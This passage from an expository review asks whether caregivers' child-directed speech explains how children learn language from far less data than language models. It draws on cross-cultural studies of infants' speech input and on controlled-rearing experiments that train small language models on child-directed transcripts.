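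Suppose parents use the correct form of a verb 70% of the time and make various mistakes the rest of the time. A child who copies them faithfully will also be right 70% of the time, but a child who always uses their most common form will be right every time. Standard training pushes a language model towards copying, because its prediction error is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Adults may also tend to copy. Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults an artificial language in which one feature varied unpredictably, and the adults learned the variation too.

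Simon is only one child, and his parents' signing contained a good deal of correct ASL. But he learned the language well from poor data he received early enough, while the adults in Miles and colleagues' study still lacked basic word order after years of exposure to a signing community. If his case is typical, children can do some of the data cleaning that the caregiver view assigns to parents.

### What fits in a genome

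If children bring so much to the task, they must have inherited it, but critics object that genes cannot carry that much information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values. Storing each pair takes two bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, compares a similar figure with the roughly 12 gigabytes needed to store a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The model is about 16 times larger than the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. The essay adds that people's genes don't vary with the language they speak, so any inherited linguistic data would have to suit every language. It concludes that humans probably inherit an ability to learn, not stored language.

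A full description of the brain's wiring is far too large to fit in the genome. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. Listing the destination of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

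This arithmetic rules out an inherited copy of a trained brain, but not a strong inherited prior. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the genome contains general rules for wiring the brain, and development "uncompresses" these rules into circuits. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a program that generates pictures of horses from a compact record of what horses have in common, without storing any particular picture.

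Engineers have built networks on this principle, using a small network to generate the connections of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that connections can be strongly compressed this way without harming performance on two tasks. Those tasks were much simpler than learning a language, so the result shows only that compact instructions can produce a working network.

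A genome could specify the brain's architecture, the rules by which synapses change, and drives such as an interest in faces and voices, all without taking much space. The expectation that new words name whole objects, as in the example of the cup, saves two bits of evidence per word, and an infant can reuse it for thousands of words. The code that defines and trains a language model is also tiny compared with the trained model.

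The environment can also save space in the genome. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) points out that if development needs a certain cue and the surroundings reliably provide it, the genes no longer have to. If every infant sees edges, for example, the genome doesn't need to specify each neuron that detects them. On this account, the prior and the standardised data evolved together, and it makes little sense to ask how much each contributes. A machine given only the data would lack the prior that evolved to use them.

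### Why schooling comes too late

Schools, textbooks and examinations standardise the data children learn from. An education ministry can decide what every ten-year-old reads and test whether they have learned it. This may help explain how a teenager learns chemistry from a single textbook, but it cannot explain how infants learn. Yang and colleagues note that children acquire their native language by about five, before most of their schooling. Children learn much earlier that cups fall.

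Schooling is also too recent and too variable for the brain to have evolved to depend on it as it depends on patterned light. Greenough and colleagues class formally taught skills as experience-dependent, along with the details of a particular language. Textbooks also give children no obvious advantage over machines, since developers train language models on them too. A school in Managua was essential to the emergence of Nicaraguan Sign Language, but mainly because it brought deaf children together. It could not have taught them the language, which did not exist until the pupils created it.

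## How much children's language input varies, and whether learning varies with it

If caregivers' preparation makes children efficient learners, children who get little child-directed speech should be much slower to learn to talk. If children need only what nearly every childhood supplies, these children should learn at about the usual pace, because they still grow up among people who talk to one another. Adults differ so widely in how much they talk to children that researchers can test these predictions without depriving any child of speech.

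### Minutes of talk per hour

The Tseltal Maya of southern Mexico carry their infants on their backs and rarely speak to them. For *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded ten children aged two months to three years for most of a day each. A small camera took a picture every 30 seconds to help show who was talking to whom. Because each minute of sound took about 50 minutes to transcribe, the researchers measured the children's input from 45 randomly chosen minutes of each day. On average, people spoke to the child for 3.6 minutes an hour, and the child could overhear another 21 minutes of talk.

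*Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) cites a study in which toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village heard 55 child-directed utterances an hour, while toddlers in Chicago heard 605. Overheard speech made up as much as 80% of what the Yucatec toddlers heard, and 91% of what children heard on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea.

Families in the same city can differ just as much. In *Language Origins Viewed in Spontaneous and Interactive Vocal Rates*, Oller, Griebel and colleagues (2019) found a 15-fold range among 12 Memphis families, from 0.32 to 4.8 child-directed utterances a minute. Even the quietest family addressed its infant more than 200 times in a 12-hour day. To compare these counts with older estimates, they assumed an utterance lasts 1.25 seconds. The table gives their figures, along with the Tseltal average and, using the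 same conversion, a figure for the most talkative Memphis family.

| Children | Child-directed speech, minutes per hour |
|---|---|
| Memphis, quietest family | 0.4 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 0.7 |
| Memphis, average | 2.4 |
| Tseltal, average | 3.6 |
| Memphis, most talkative family | 6 |
| !Kung, southern Africa | 6 |
| Boston, poorer families | 6 |
| Boston, middle-class families | 10 |

These figures depend heavily on the method. The average Memphis infant appears to get less child-directed speech than the average Tseltal child, yet Foushee and Srinivasan cite North American estimates that are at least three times the Tseltal rate. Casillas and colleagues cite another estimate for the Tsimane of up to 4.8 minutes an hour, seven times the figure in the table. Parents also talk more when they know researchers are watching. In the laboratory, Oller and colleagues recorded more than 12 child-directed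 utterances a minute, about six times the rate in homes.

The comparison between the Yucatec village and Chicago is more reliable, because the same researchers recorded both. But they used one-hour videos, and the camera may have prompted the American parents to talk more than usual. The difference is probably real, but the 11-fold figure is uncertain.

Caregivers also do not always prepare their speech to children in the way the caregiver view assumes. Farran, Lee and colleagues checked American and Lebanese mothers' utterances to their infants for features such as high pitch, drawn-out syllables and a sing-song melody in *Cross-Cultural Register Differences in Infant-Directed Speech* (2016). A third of the utterances had none of these features and could have been meant for an adult.

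Tseltal parents may change their voices even less, or in ways that outsiders don't notice. In *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages* (Soderstrom, Casillas and colleagues, 2021), Canadians listened to clips in languages they didn't know and guessed whether the speaker was addressing a child. They were right 82% of the time for Farsi but only 52% for Tseltal, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Trained listeners reached 81% for Tseltal, so the clips contained some clues. The Tseltal test was probably harder because its clips came from daily life, while the Farsi mothers were showing toys to their infants in a set task.

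### Babbling and first words

Casillas and colleagues found no obvious delay in the Tseltal children's speech. Around their first birthday, 58% of their vocalisations contained speech-like syllables, compared with about 60% in an American study. All five children aged 14 months or older combined words, which Western children typically start to do just after 18 months. By age five, most Tseltal children speak competently and help look after their younger siblings.

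Babbling is a weak test of the caregiver view, because it hardly depends on what infants hear from their parents. Oller and colleagues report that well-formed syllables such as "dada" appear at five to eight months regardless of family income, premature birth or language. Deafness and some other clinical conditions delay them. First words and word combinations are a better test, since vocabulary varies with children's surroundings. But Casillas and colleagues studied only ten children, each of a different age, so they could easily have missed a delay of a few months.

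The Tseltal children may also have benefited from hearing much of the speech addressed to them in bursts. In the most interactive minutes of the day, people spoke to them at a rate of 13 minutes an hour, nearly four times the average. Casillas and colleagues cite an experiment in which children sometimes learned words better from concentrated bursts. Casillas cautions that the results "do not mean that child-directed speech doesn't matter", in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*.

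### Greetings that nobody says to infants

Foushee and Srinivasan directly tested whether Tseltal infants learn words from overheard speech. The infants could not yet walk and spent most of the day in a sling on their mother's back, coming out only to sleep and bathe. Earlier fieldwork suggests that when Tseltal adults do speak to infants, they mostly give short commands such as "don't cry".

In the first experiment, 21 infants aged 5 to 15 months sat on their mothers' laps in front of two screens. One screen might show a baby and the other some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed so she couldn't give away the answer. She heard a sentence through headphones, such as "look at the sheep", and repeated it aloud while a camera recorded where the infant looked. The infants didn't have to point or speak, so the test suited those who weren't used to adults questioning them.

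An infant might look at a picture of a baby rather than one of corn because it prefers faces. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore measured the share of time the infant looked at a picture when the mother named it, and subtracted the share for the same picture when she named the other one. A positive score suggests that the infant knew at least one of the words.

The average score was positive for all eight pairs of nouns and for 17 of the 21 infants. The table compares the infants' scores with those from an earlier American study.

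| Age | Tseltal infants, percentage points | American infants, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 months | 4 | 7 |
| 10 to 13 months | 13 | 6 |
| 14 to 16 months | 25 | 29 |

The Tseltal infants don't appear to be far behind, if they are behind at all. But each Tseltal age group had only a few infants, and the American study used different words and pictures. Foushee and Srinivasan say they set out to test the claim that infants need plenty of child-directed speech to learn their first words, not to compare the two populations.

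The infants might have learned these nouns from the little speech that people addressed to them. The second experiment therefore used four respectful greetings that Tseltal adults exchange. The right greeting depends on the other person's sex and age, and none suits an infant, so infants can learn them only by overhearing. Twenty-one infants, 17 of whom had taken part in the first experiment, saw pairs of faces, such as an old woman and a young man, while their mothers spoke a greeting that suited one of the two faces.

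The results were positive but less certain. Eleven of the 15 infants with enough data for the subtraction looked more at the right face, and their average score was 14 percentage points, but the main tests across infants fell just short of statistical significance. A second analysis compared each infant's looking before and after the greeting, which let the researchers use more of the data. The odds of looking at the right face rose by 30%, which was clearly significant. However, this analysis divided looking time into 20-millisecond slices. An infant who is looking at a face in one slice is almost certain to be looking at it in the next, so the result is probably less precise than it appears.

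Even if the infants did know the greetings, they may not learn as easily from all overheard speech. Tseltal greetings are frequent, loud and ritualised, with a distinctive melody, so they share some of the features that are supposed to make child-directed speech easy to learn from. The faces in each pair also differed in both sex and age, so an infant could choose correctly by knowing only one of these distinctions.

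Being carried in a sling may also help infants learn from overheard speech. An infant looking over its mother's shoulder hears her clearly and can often see the person or thing she is talking about. Few adults prepare this speech for the infant, but the infant's position affects which speech it hears. An infant listening from a cot in another room might learn much less.

*Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, a study of infants in Peru, suggests that speech around an infant, particularly from other children, can be an important source of input.

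### More child-directed speech, more words

Vocabulary provides the best evidence for the caregiver view. Cristia compares figures from three studies and finds that in each, children who heard more child-directed speech had larger vocabularies at around age three. The longest-running, Hart and Risley's 1995 study of American families, grouped children by their parents' socioeconomic status.

| Family status | Words addressed to the child by age three | Different words recorded from the child | Words learned per million heard |
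|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 million | 525 | 66 |
| Middle | 16.5 million | 749 | 45 |
| Highest | 28.5 million | 1,116 | 39 |

Children in the highest group heard 3.6 times as many words as those in the lowest, and their recorded vocabulary was about twice as large. Those who heard the least therefore learned the most per million words heard, possibly because common words come up often even in a small amount of speech, so additional speech repeats many words a child already knows. Some of the difference in vocabulary may also come from the method, because the researchers counted words that children said in recordings, and talkative children say more of the words they know.

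Weisleder and Fernald tested whether overheard speech has the same effect. They recorded each child for about 16 hours, used software to estimate the number of words, and had caregivers fill in a vocabulary checklist. Soderstrom and colleagues cite this study and another as evidence that more child-directed speech is associated with faster vocabulary growth, while overheard speech generally isn't. Foushee and Srinivasan add that no study had found faster vocabulary growth in children with more speech to overhear at home.

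The Yucatec study supports the caregiver view even where adults talk little to children. According to Casillas and colleagues, the variety of words that people addressed to the children at 24 months predicted how many words the children knew at 35 months.

These findings don't contradict the experiment with greetings. A correlation shows whether children who overhear more also learn more, and they may not if most children already overhear as much as they can use. A child who overhears 20 minutes of conversation an hour may learn from it without learning any faster from 30. Many words in adult conversation also refer to things that aren't present, so a child who can't follow the conversation gets little from the extra ten minutes.

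Children may also learn to draw information from the kind of speech they usually get. In preliminary results that Laura Shneidman described to Scientific American, American children remembered more when someone taught them directly, while Mayan children remembered new information from both directed and overheard speech. If larger studies confirm this, correlations from American homes may underestimate what overheard speech can teach, because American children have learned to ignore it.

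### Talkative parents and talkative children

Children who hear more speech may have larger vocabularies for reasons other than the speech. Parents who talk a lot also pass on their genes, which may make their children quick to learn language. Children who talk early may also prompt their parents to say more.

The largest study of everyday speech, *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023), cannot separate these explanations. It pooled more than 40,000 hours of recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months, and software estimated how often the children and nearby adults vocalised. For every additional 100 adult vocalisations an hour, children produced 27 more, and the association strengthened with age. The software couldn't distinguish child-directed from overheard speech, and the main measure was how much children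 vocalised, not how many words they knew.

In these data, adults didn't talk more around older children or around children without language difficulties. Bergelson and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that talkative children prompt adults to talk more. But adults could direct more of their talk to the child without talking more overall. The Tseltal children overheard less speech as they got older, although child-directed speech didn't clearly increase.

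Bergelson's research at Duke University provides evidence that children influence how much their parents talk to them. According to Cosmos, the team made day-long recordings of babies every month from 6 to 18 months of age and found that parents talked more to their children once they had started talking. The Sector's *Children actively influence their language environments as they grow, Duke study finds* quotes Bergelson's explanation that caretakers "just talk to talkers more".

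Bergelson and colleagues cite a study of adopted children aged 15 to 73 months, whose vocabulary size was related to the length or variety of their adoptive mothers' utterances. Shared genes therefore cannot be the only explanation for this link. However, an adopted child who talks a lot can still prompt the mother to use longer sentences.

Bergelson and colleagues found no reliable association between a mother's education and how much her child vocalised. They cite a review of earlier studies in which social status correlated at 0.34 with the amount of speech directed at children, but at only 0.09 with the amount of all speech around them. If overheard speech counts as data, poorer children may get nearly as much data as richer ones.

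Results also depend on the children's age. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* found no meaningful difference in how much adult talk children heard based on their mothers' education, although individual families ranged from under 4,000 words a day to over 35,000. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, from the same project, found that a gap opened between 12 and 18 months as less educated families began to talk less. Children start to talk at about this age, so their own speech may contribute to the gap.

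### What coaching trials can show

A randomised trial can avoid these problems. Researchers encourage a randomly chosen group of parents to talk more to their children, then compare those children with the children of parents who got no such advice. Because the groups are random, they should have similar genes and equally talkative children at the start. Cristia cites work by Weber, Fernald and Diop as an example.

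Cristia predicts that successful coaching would have a large effect on vocabulary, little or none on how infants learn the sounds of their language, and a mixed effect on grammar. This pattern would be better evidence than a general improvement, because it would suggest that only some parts of language depend on the amount of child-directed speech.

Parents coached to talk more may also watch their child more closely and name what the child is looking at. Cristia notes that this could help children learn words without helping them learn sounds, which would produce the predicted pattern for a different reason.

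Even a perfectly run trial of this kind would not isolate the value of preparation, because the coached children would hear more words as well as better prepared ones, and any learner might benefit from more data. To test the caregiver view, researchers need to compare equal amounts of child-directed and ordinary speech. The review by Kempe and colleagues showed that few have done so for grammar or word meaning. The case for prepared speech therefore still rests largely on correlations and on vocabulary, with little evidence about how children learn grammar.

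### How much data each result implies

Cristia proposes using differences between children to work out how much data a theory of learning requires. A theory requires less data if it assumes that the child has a strong prior or has less to learn, and more if it assumes that the child ignores most of the speech around them. The table applies this reasoning to possible findings.

| Finding | What it implies about the data children need |
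|---|---|
| Children learn equally well however much speech they get | Even the child who gets the least has enough |
| Learning depends on child-directed speech alone | Overheard speech doesn't count, so the child needs more speech around it in total |
| Learning depends on replies to the child's own sounds | Only a small part of child-directed speech counts, and quiet or unresponsive homes hold children back most |
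| Learning depends on all speech within hearing | A count of child-directed speech understates the child's data |

Learning the sounds of a language comes closest to the first row. Cristia finds little sign that early sound learning depends on how much speech infants hear, and infers that infants have strong priors and don't need to learn many words first. But the evidence for this is thin. Cristia knew of only one study that had tested whether infants' perception of sounds varies with family status. A typical experiment on how infants distinguish vowels has about 17 participants, but about 70 would be needed to show that sound learning depends less on input than vocabulary does.

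Sounds may also be easy to learn. Cristia cites an estimate that storing what a speaker knows about the basic sounds of a language takes only about 750 bits. Storing the meanings of words takes far more. If sounds require so little data, a child without a strong prior might learn them just as well, and every home might supply enough.

Vocabulary has to depend on data, whatever the learner's prior, because no infant can be born knowing that English speakers call a cup a "cup". A child who hears fewer words will meet some of them later or not at all. Even so, the differences linked to family status are moderate. Cristia cites a correlation of 0.26 between family status and how well children process words, so status accounts for about 7% of the variation in word processing. Foushee and Srinivasan cite one study with a larger effect, in which two-year-olds from poorer American families were six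 months behind children from richer ones.

Tseltal children babble, understand common nouns and combine words at roughly the usual ages, which fits the view that all children get the same essentials. But how many words a child knows at a given age seems to depend partly on how much people talk to the child, as the caregiver view predicts.

Defenders of the caregiver view can reply that a few minutes of child-directed speech an hour may be enough, and that only children who received none could prove them wrong. Cristia knows of no verified case of children who learned to speak without anyone addressing them, so the first few minutes could matter far more than the rest.

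But if a few minutes are enough, the learner must use them remarkably well. Cristia estimates that child-directed speech ranges across cultures from about 5 million to 30 million words. DeepSeek's training text, at 25 trillion words, is about 800,000 times the larger figure and 5 million times the smaller. If only child-directed speech counts, the data gap between children and machines is even larger for the children who hear the least. If overheard speech also counts, Tseltal children have nearly seven times as much data, but most of it is not prepared for them.

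## Whether child-directed speech is better training data for language models

Since 2021, several teams have compared child-directed speech with other text using controlled rearing, in which the learner stays the same and only the data varies. If child-directed speech is especially easy to learn from, a model trained on it should learn more than an identical model trained on the same amount of other text.

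### Rearing a model on transcripts

A controlled-rearing experiment starts with two or more text corpora cut to about the same length. One usually comes from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, and another often from Wikipedia. Researchers train an untrained copy of the same network on each corpus, with the same settings, and give every copy the same test. They usually repeat this from several random starting points, because chance alone can change a score by a point or more.

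Most of the networks are either GPT-2 models, which predict each word from the words before it, or RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The usual test is a set of minimal pairs. BLiMP, the standard set, contains many words that rarely come up in speech to children, so some researchers use Zorro, a similar test with a simpler vocabulary.

CHILDES is small and covers some ages much better than others. Its English transcripts contain about 29 million words, but only about 15 million once speaker labels and transcribers' notes are removed. Around 90% of the material comes from conversations with children aged two to five, so the experiments provide little evidence about the speech that infants hear in their first year.

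### BabyBERTa and the 6,000-fold difference

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained BabyBERTa, a small model, on 5 million words of American speech to children aged one to six. It scored 80.5% on Zorro, a grammar test they designed for the study. The original RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words of mostly web text, scored 81.0%. Training took two hours on one graphics card for BabyBERTa and a day on 1,024 cards for RoBERTa.

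BabyBERTa differed from RoBERTa in its design and training as well as its data, so comparing their scores does not show that one word of child-directed speech is as useful as 6,000 words from the web. When Huebner and colleagues trained the original RoBERTa design on the same 5 million words, it scored only 59.2%. The child-directed speech could not produce the high score without the other changes.

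The most important change was to RoBERTa's training task, which is to guess words in a text. In a tenth of cases, the word to be guessed is left visible, so the model can copy it. Removing these cases raised the score from 56.4% to 80.5%.

Even this improvement depended on how the researchers scored the test. They showed each model sentences with no words hidden, which puts a model that has learned to copy visible words at a disadvantage. Another method hides each word in turn and measures how well the model guesses it. Scored this way, BabyBERTa got 78.0% without the easy cases and 77.6% with them. The original RoBERTa got 90.2%, about 12 points higher, although the two models had nearly tied under the first method.

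Huebner and colleagues also trained BabyBERTa on other corpora of roughly the same size, which is a fairer test of the training data. It scored 77.2% with child-directed speech, 73.0% with Wikipedia and 79.0% with news articles that professional writers had simplified for schoolchildren. The Wikipedia model did especially badly on questions. At least 40% of the sentences in the child-directed corpus are questions, compared with no more than 1% in Wikipedia.

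These experiments allow a rough estimate of how many times more Wikipedia text BabyBERTa would need to match its score from child-directed speech. Training on three Wikipedia corpora together brought its score to 78.9%, slightly above the 77.2% it got from child-directed speech. Each Wikipedia corpus had about 500,000 sentences averaging nearly 25 words, so the three contained about 37 million words, or seven times as many as the child-directed corpus. Child-directed speech therefore probably reduced the data needed for this test by no more than a factor of seven. That would be valuable to an engineer, but it is far smaller than a data gap of several hundred thousandfold.

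Variety in the training data helped more than child-directed speech did. Training on a mixture of child-directed speech, simplified news and Wikipedia gave a score of 83.8%, about five points higher than training on the three Wikipedia corpora together.

### Five corpora of 29 million words

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) compared five corpora of about 29 million words each, using 24.5 million words of each for training. The corpora were CHILDES, Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, the mixed corpus from the BabyLM challenge, and TinyDialogues, a set of conversations with children written by GPT-4. They tested grammar with Zorro and measured how closely each model's measure of similarity in meaning between words correlated with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

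| Training data | Grammar, GPT-2 | Word similarity, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES transcripts | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% |

GPT-2 learned grammar about equally well from the children's transcripts and from Wikipedia, and better from subtitles and from the mixture. The subtitles are the most relevant comparison for the caregiver view, because a child whose parents didn't simplify their speech would hear adult conversation rather than encyclopedia articles. Film dialogue only approximates such conversation, but GPT-2 did better on both tests when trained on it than when trained on the transcripts.

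The corpora ranked quite differently for RoBERTa. The mixture, which was best for GPT-2's grammar, was among the worst for RoBERTa's, and it scored well only when trained on the synthetic dialogues. The value of a corpus as training data therefore depends on the learner. Child-directed speech could be excellent data for a child even though neither model benefited much from it.

The transcripts also have defects that a child's experience doesn't. They contain unfinished sentences and some garbled words, and Feng and colleagues kept the children's own speech in the training data because the conversations would make little sense without it. GPT-4's dialogues have none of these faults and cover a wider range of ages and topics, so their advantage over the transcripts doesn't show that simplified language is better in general.

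### Training in order of age

Speech to children becomes more complex as they grow, so it might serve as a curriculum. To test this, Feng and colleagues divided the CHILDES conversations into five groups by the child's age and trained GPT-2 on each group ten times before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6% on grammar when it started with the youngest children, 77.6% when it started with the oldest and 76.9% when the order was random. Repeated runs varied by more than a point, so there was no sign that the natural order helped.

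Shuffling the order of utterances within each conversation lowered the grammar score slightly, from 78.3% to 77.3%, and hurt performance on word similarity more. Each utterance has only about four words, so the model presumably relies on neighbouring utterances to learn what words mean.

The BabyBERTa experiments had produced a more encouraging result. A model trained on child-directed speech and then simplified news scored 80.3%, compared with 74.3% for the reverse order. When Wikipedia replaced child-directed speech, the order made no significant difference. However, Huebner and colleagues note that training on the corpora in sequence generally gave worse results than mixing their sentences at random. Starting with child-directed speech may only offset part of the harm done by keeping the two corpora separate.

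Other teams have ordered training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, none of these methods has consistently improved BabyLM models. Ordering text by how each piece affects the model's own predictions has had a larger effect, though nobody knows whether anything similar happens in children. Such an order resembles how parents adjust to a particular child.

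The age-order experiment is also a weak test of children's curriculum. Most of the conversations involve children who can already talk, so the model never gets the long period of very simple input that children hear first. The model also goes through each age group ten times, while a child hears each conversation once.

### Agreement in English, French and German

Test sentences can favour one corpus because their words appear in it more often. One standard test of subject-verb agreement includes a sentence with the word "author", which appears 673 times in a small Wikipedia corpus and twice in a child-directed corpus of the same size. A model trained on child-directed speech might have learned the rule but still fail because the word was so rare in its training data.

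Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, designed a test to avoid this problem. They used only words that both models had met in training, and made two versions of the test, choosing common and rare words according to a different corpus for each. They kept the verb the same and changed the subject, so the model had to rate "arrives" as more likely after "the farmer next to the guards" than after "the farmers next to the guards". The table shows results for GPT-2 models trained on 2.3 million to 4.3 million words. Where it gives a range, the ends are the results from the two versions.

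| Test | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar, BLiMP | 61% | 61% |
| English grammar, Zorro | 76% | 69% |
| English agreement, standard test | 60% | 71% |
| French agreement, standard test | 64% | 80% |
| German agreement, standard test | 69% | 81% |
| English agreement, frequency controlled | 63% | 72–75% |
| French agreement, frequency controlled | 67–78% | 86–88% |
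| German agreement, frequency controlled | 69–73% | 82–83% |

Models trained on Wikipedia did better on grammatical agreement in all three languages, even after the correction for word frequency. Models trained on child-directed speech did better only on Zorro, and their advantage came partly from sentences involving questions, as expected if models do best on the constructions that appear most often in their training data.

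Padovani and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's advantage comes from its variety. In the English child-directed corpus, 7% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 29% in Wikipedia. A model can memorise sequences that recur often, but it needs a more general rule to predict sequences it has never seen. Models that relied more on word frequency tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was moderate and not statistically significant, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

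Subject-verb agreement may also be an unfavourable test for child-directed speech. Sentences in this speech average about six words, so few words usually separate a subject from its verb. Parents also sometimes leave the ending off a verb when they talk to children, which gives a model incorrect examples.

Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, got better results from child-directed speech than from Wikipedia. They trained BabyBERTa models on 2.5 million words and tested them on the same standard agreement sentences. Child-directed speech scored 58.8% against 50.3% in English, and 59.5% against 51.0% in French. Padovani and colleagues had used an even smaller French corpus, so the amount of data cannot explain why the two studies disagree, but the type of model or the scoring method may.

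The Wikipedia models in this experiment scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned almost nothing about agreement. Child-directed speech also lost its advantage when models learned English and French together. Models trained on Wikipedia then scored 63.1% on the English test, compared with 53.9% for those trained on child-directed speech.

Wikipedia was also better for most of the tasks that involve meaning. After further training on an English question-answering task, the model trained on Wikipedia first scored 45.6 out of 100, and the model trained on child-directed speech first scored 23.4. But the questions in this task are about Wikipedia articles, so the comparison favoured the model trained on Wikipedia first.

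### Learning what verbs mean

The studies of children link child-directed speech to vocabulary more clearly than to grammar. Such speech might therefore help models learn what words mean, even if it doesn't help them learn syntax. A 2021 study of English argued that it is especially good for learning verbs, because its repetitive phrases let a learner work out a verb's meaning without knowing much grammar.

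In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words each of child-directed speech, adult conversation, general written English and Wikipedia. The adult conversation came mainly from video calls between strangers. In the test, a model had to give a real sentence such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" a higher probability than the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit".

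The model trained on child-directed speech chose the right verb 92.9% of the time. Scrambling the word order within each training sentence lowered its accuracy by 13 points. The drop was about the same for adult conversation, but 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for general written English. Spoken language in general thus seems to have a small advantage for learning verbs without word order.

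Child-directed speech did stand out in that its model learned verbs well before grammar, and the difference between the two remained larger than for any other corpus. After one pass through the data, the model chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but was still below 60% on agreement.

This pattern resembles the way children know many words before they speak in correct sentences, but it doesn't show that child-directed speech teaches verbs faster. Padovani and colleagues tested each model on sentences from its own type of text, because models did poorly on the other types. Sentences from adult books may be harder to complete than sentences from conversations with toddlers.

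### Transcripts from twenty families

CHILDES combines many studies that used different methods. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues instead used transcripts from a single project that recorded young children at home with head cameras. The 20 English-speaking families each contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million.

The models' grammar improved with more data. GPT-2 averaged 55.2% on Zorro when trained on one family's data. It scored 58.1% with data from the family that had contributed the most, and 67.1% with data from all 20 families. Its knowledge of the world did not improve. It scored about 50% at choosing between plausible and implausible statements about everyday physical and social situations, no matter how much of the data it was trained on.

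A toddler who has heard a similar amount of language knows a lot about everyday situations. Parents seldom explain that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, because the child can see it happen. The models' failure is therefore good evidence that children don't get such knowledge from the words in these conversations alone, but we can infer little from it about how efficiently children learn from everything else.

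If all children get the same essential data, models trained on different families should learn similar basics, but the results neither confirm nor refute this. Models trained on families with similar amounts of data scored several points apart, but so did models trained on the same data from different starting points. Combining several families without increasing the amount of text brought no consistent benefit. With so little data, the models learned too few of the basics for a comparison to be very informative.

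Feng and colleagues also looked for features of the transcripts that predicted how well a model would perform. The strongest predictors included how well each word predicts the next and how much the child and the caregiver said. These findings are tentative because, with 175 features and only 25 datasets, some features could look important by chance.

Children tend to learn a word earlier if it is common in what they hear. Adding the probability a model gave the word to a simple word count didn't better predict when children learn it.

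### What the best BabyLM entries learn from

The BabyLM challenge limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words but lets them choose their own text. If child-directed speech were exceptionally good data for these models, successful teams should use a lot of it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* shows that they mostly don't.

GPT-BERT, the winner of the second BabyLM challenge, was trained on text that came one third from the official corpus and the rest from educational web pages and synthetic text. Only about a tenth was child-directed speech. In the third challenge, the winner of the 10-million-word category used no child-directed speech, although more than half of its text was other transcribed speech. The winner of the 100-million-word category used 29% child-directed speech.

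The winners had different designs as well as different data, so their scores don't measure how much each kind of text helped. They do show that a model can do well without child-directed speech. The review finds no consistent pattern across studies. It notes that in Yang and colleagues' experiments on the poverty of the stimulus, GPT-2 models did better when trained on a mixture designed to resemble children's input than on Wikipedia.

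The limits on data are also looser than they seem. Before the third challenge, entrants could train on the same text any number of times, and since then they have been allowed ten passes. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion words. Children may replay some conversations in memory, but nobody knows how often.

The 2026 BabyLM challenge has added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May the best English entry in the 100-million-word category scored 80.75% on BLiMP. GPT-BERT had already reached 86% with the same amount of text, and people score around 90%.

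### Dialogue, rewards and sound

Most of these experiments treat child-directed speech as separate sentences, although caregivers produce much of it in reply to a child. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on short exchanges between children and caregivers, totalling 10 million words. Each example contained three consecutive turns and at least two speakers.

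The model was poor at grammar, scoring 56% on BLiMP compared with 72% for a standard baseline. It did better than the baseline at conversation. Given a caregiver's remark and two replies from the child, one real and one taken at random from elsewhere, it chose the real reply 64% of the time, compared with 58% for the baseline. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised its score to 68% but did not improve its grammar.

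The researchers then tried to imitate feedback. The model answered caregivers' remarks, and a larger language model helped judge the answers, for example by rating how well they fitted the conversation. The researchers used these judgements as rewards to train the model to give better answers. This training made it slightly worse at choosing the real reply and did not improve its grammar overall.

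Padovani and colleagues describe similar results from other teams. One team rewarded a model for avoiding the kinds of sentences that lead parents to ask a child for clarification, and another rewarded a model for writing summaries that helped a second model answer questions. Neither reward reliably improved scores on grammar tests. A third team improved word learning by having a more advanced model guide a less advanced one, so feedback may help with vocabulary even if it does little for grammar.

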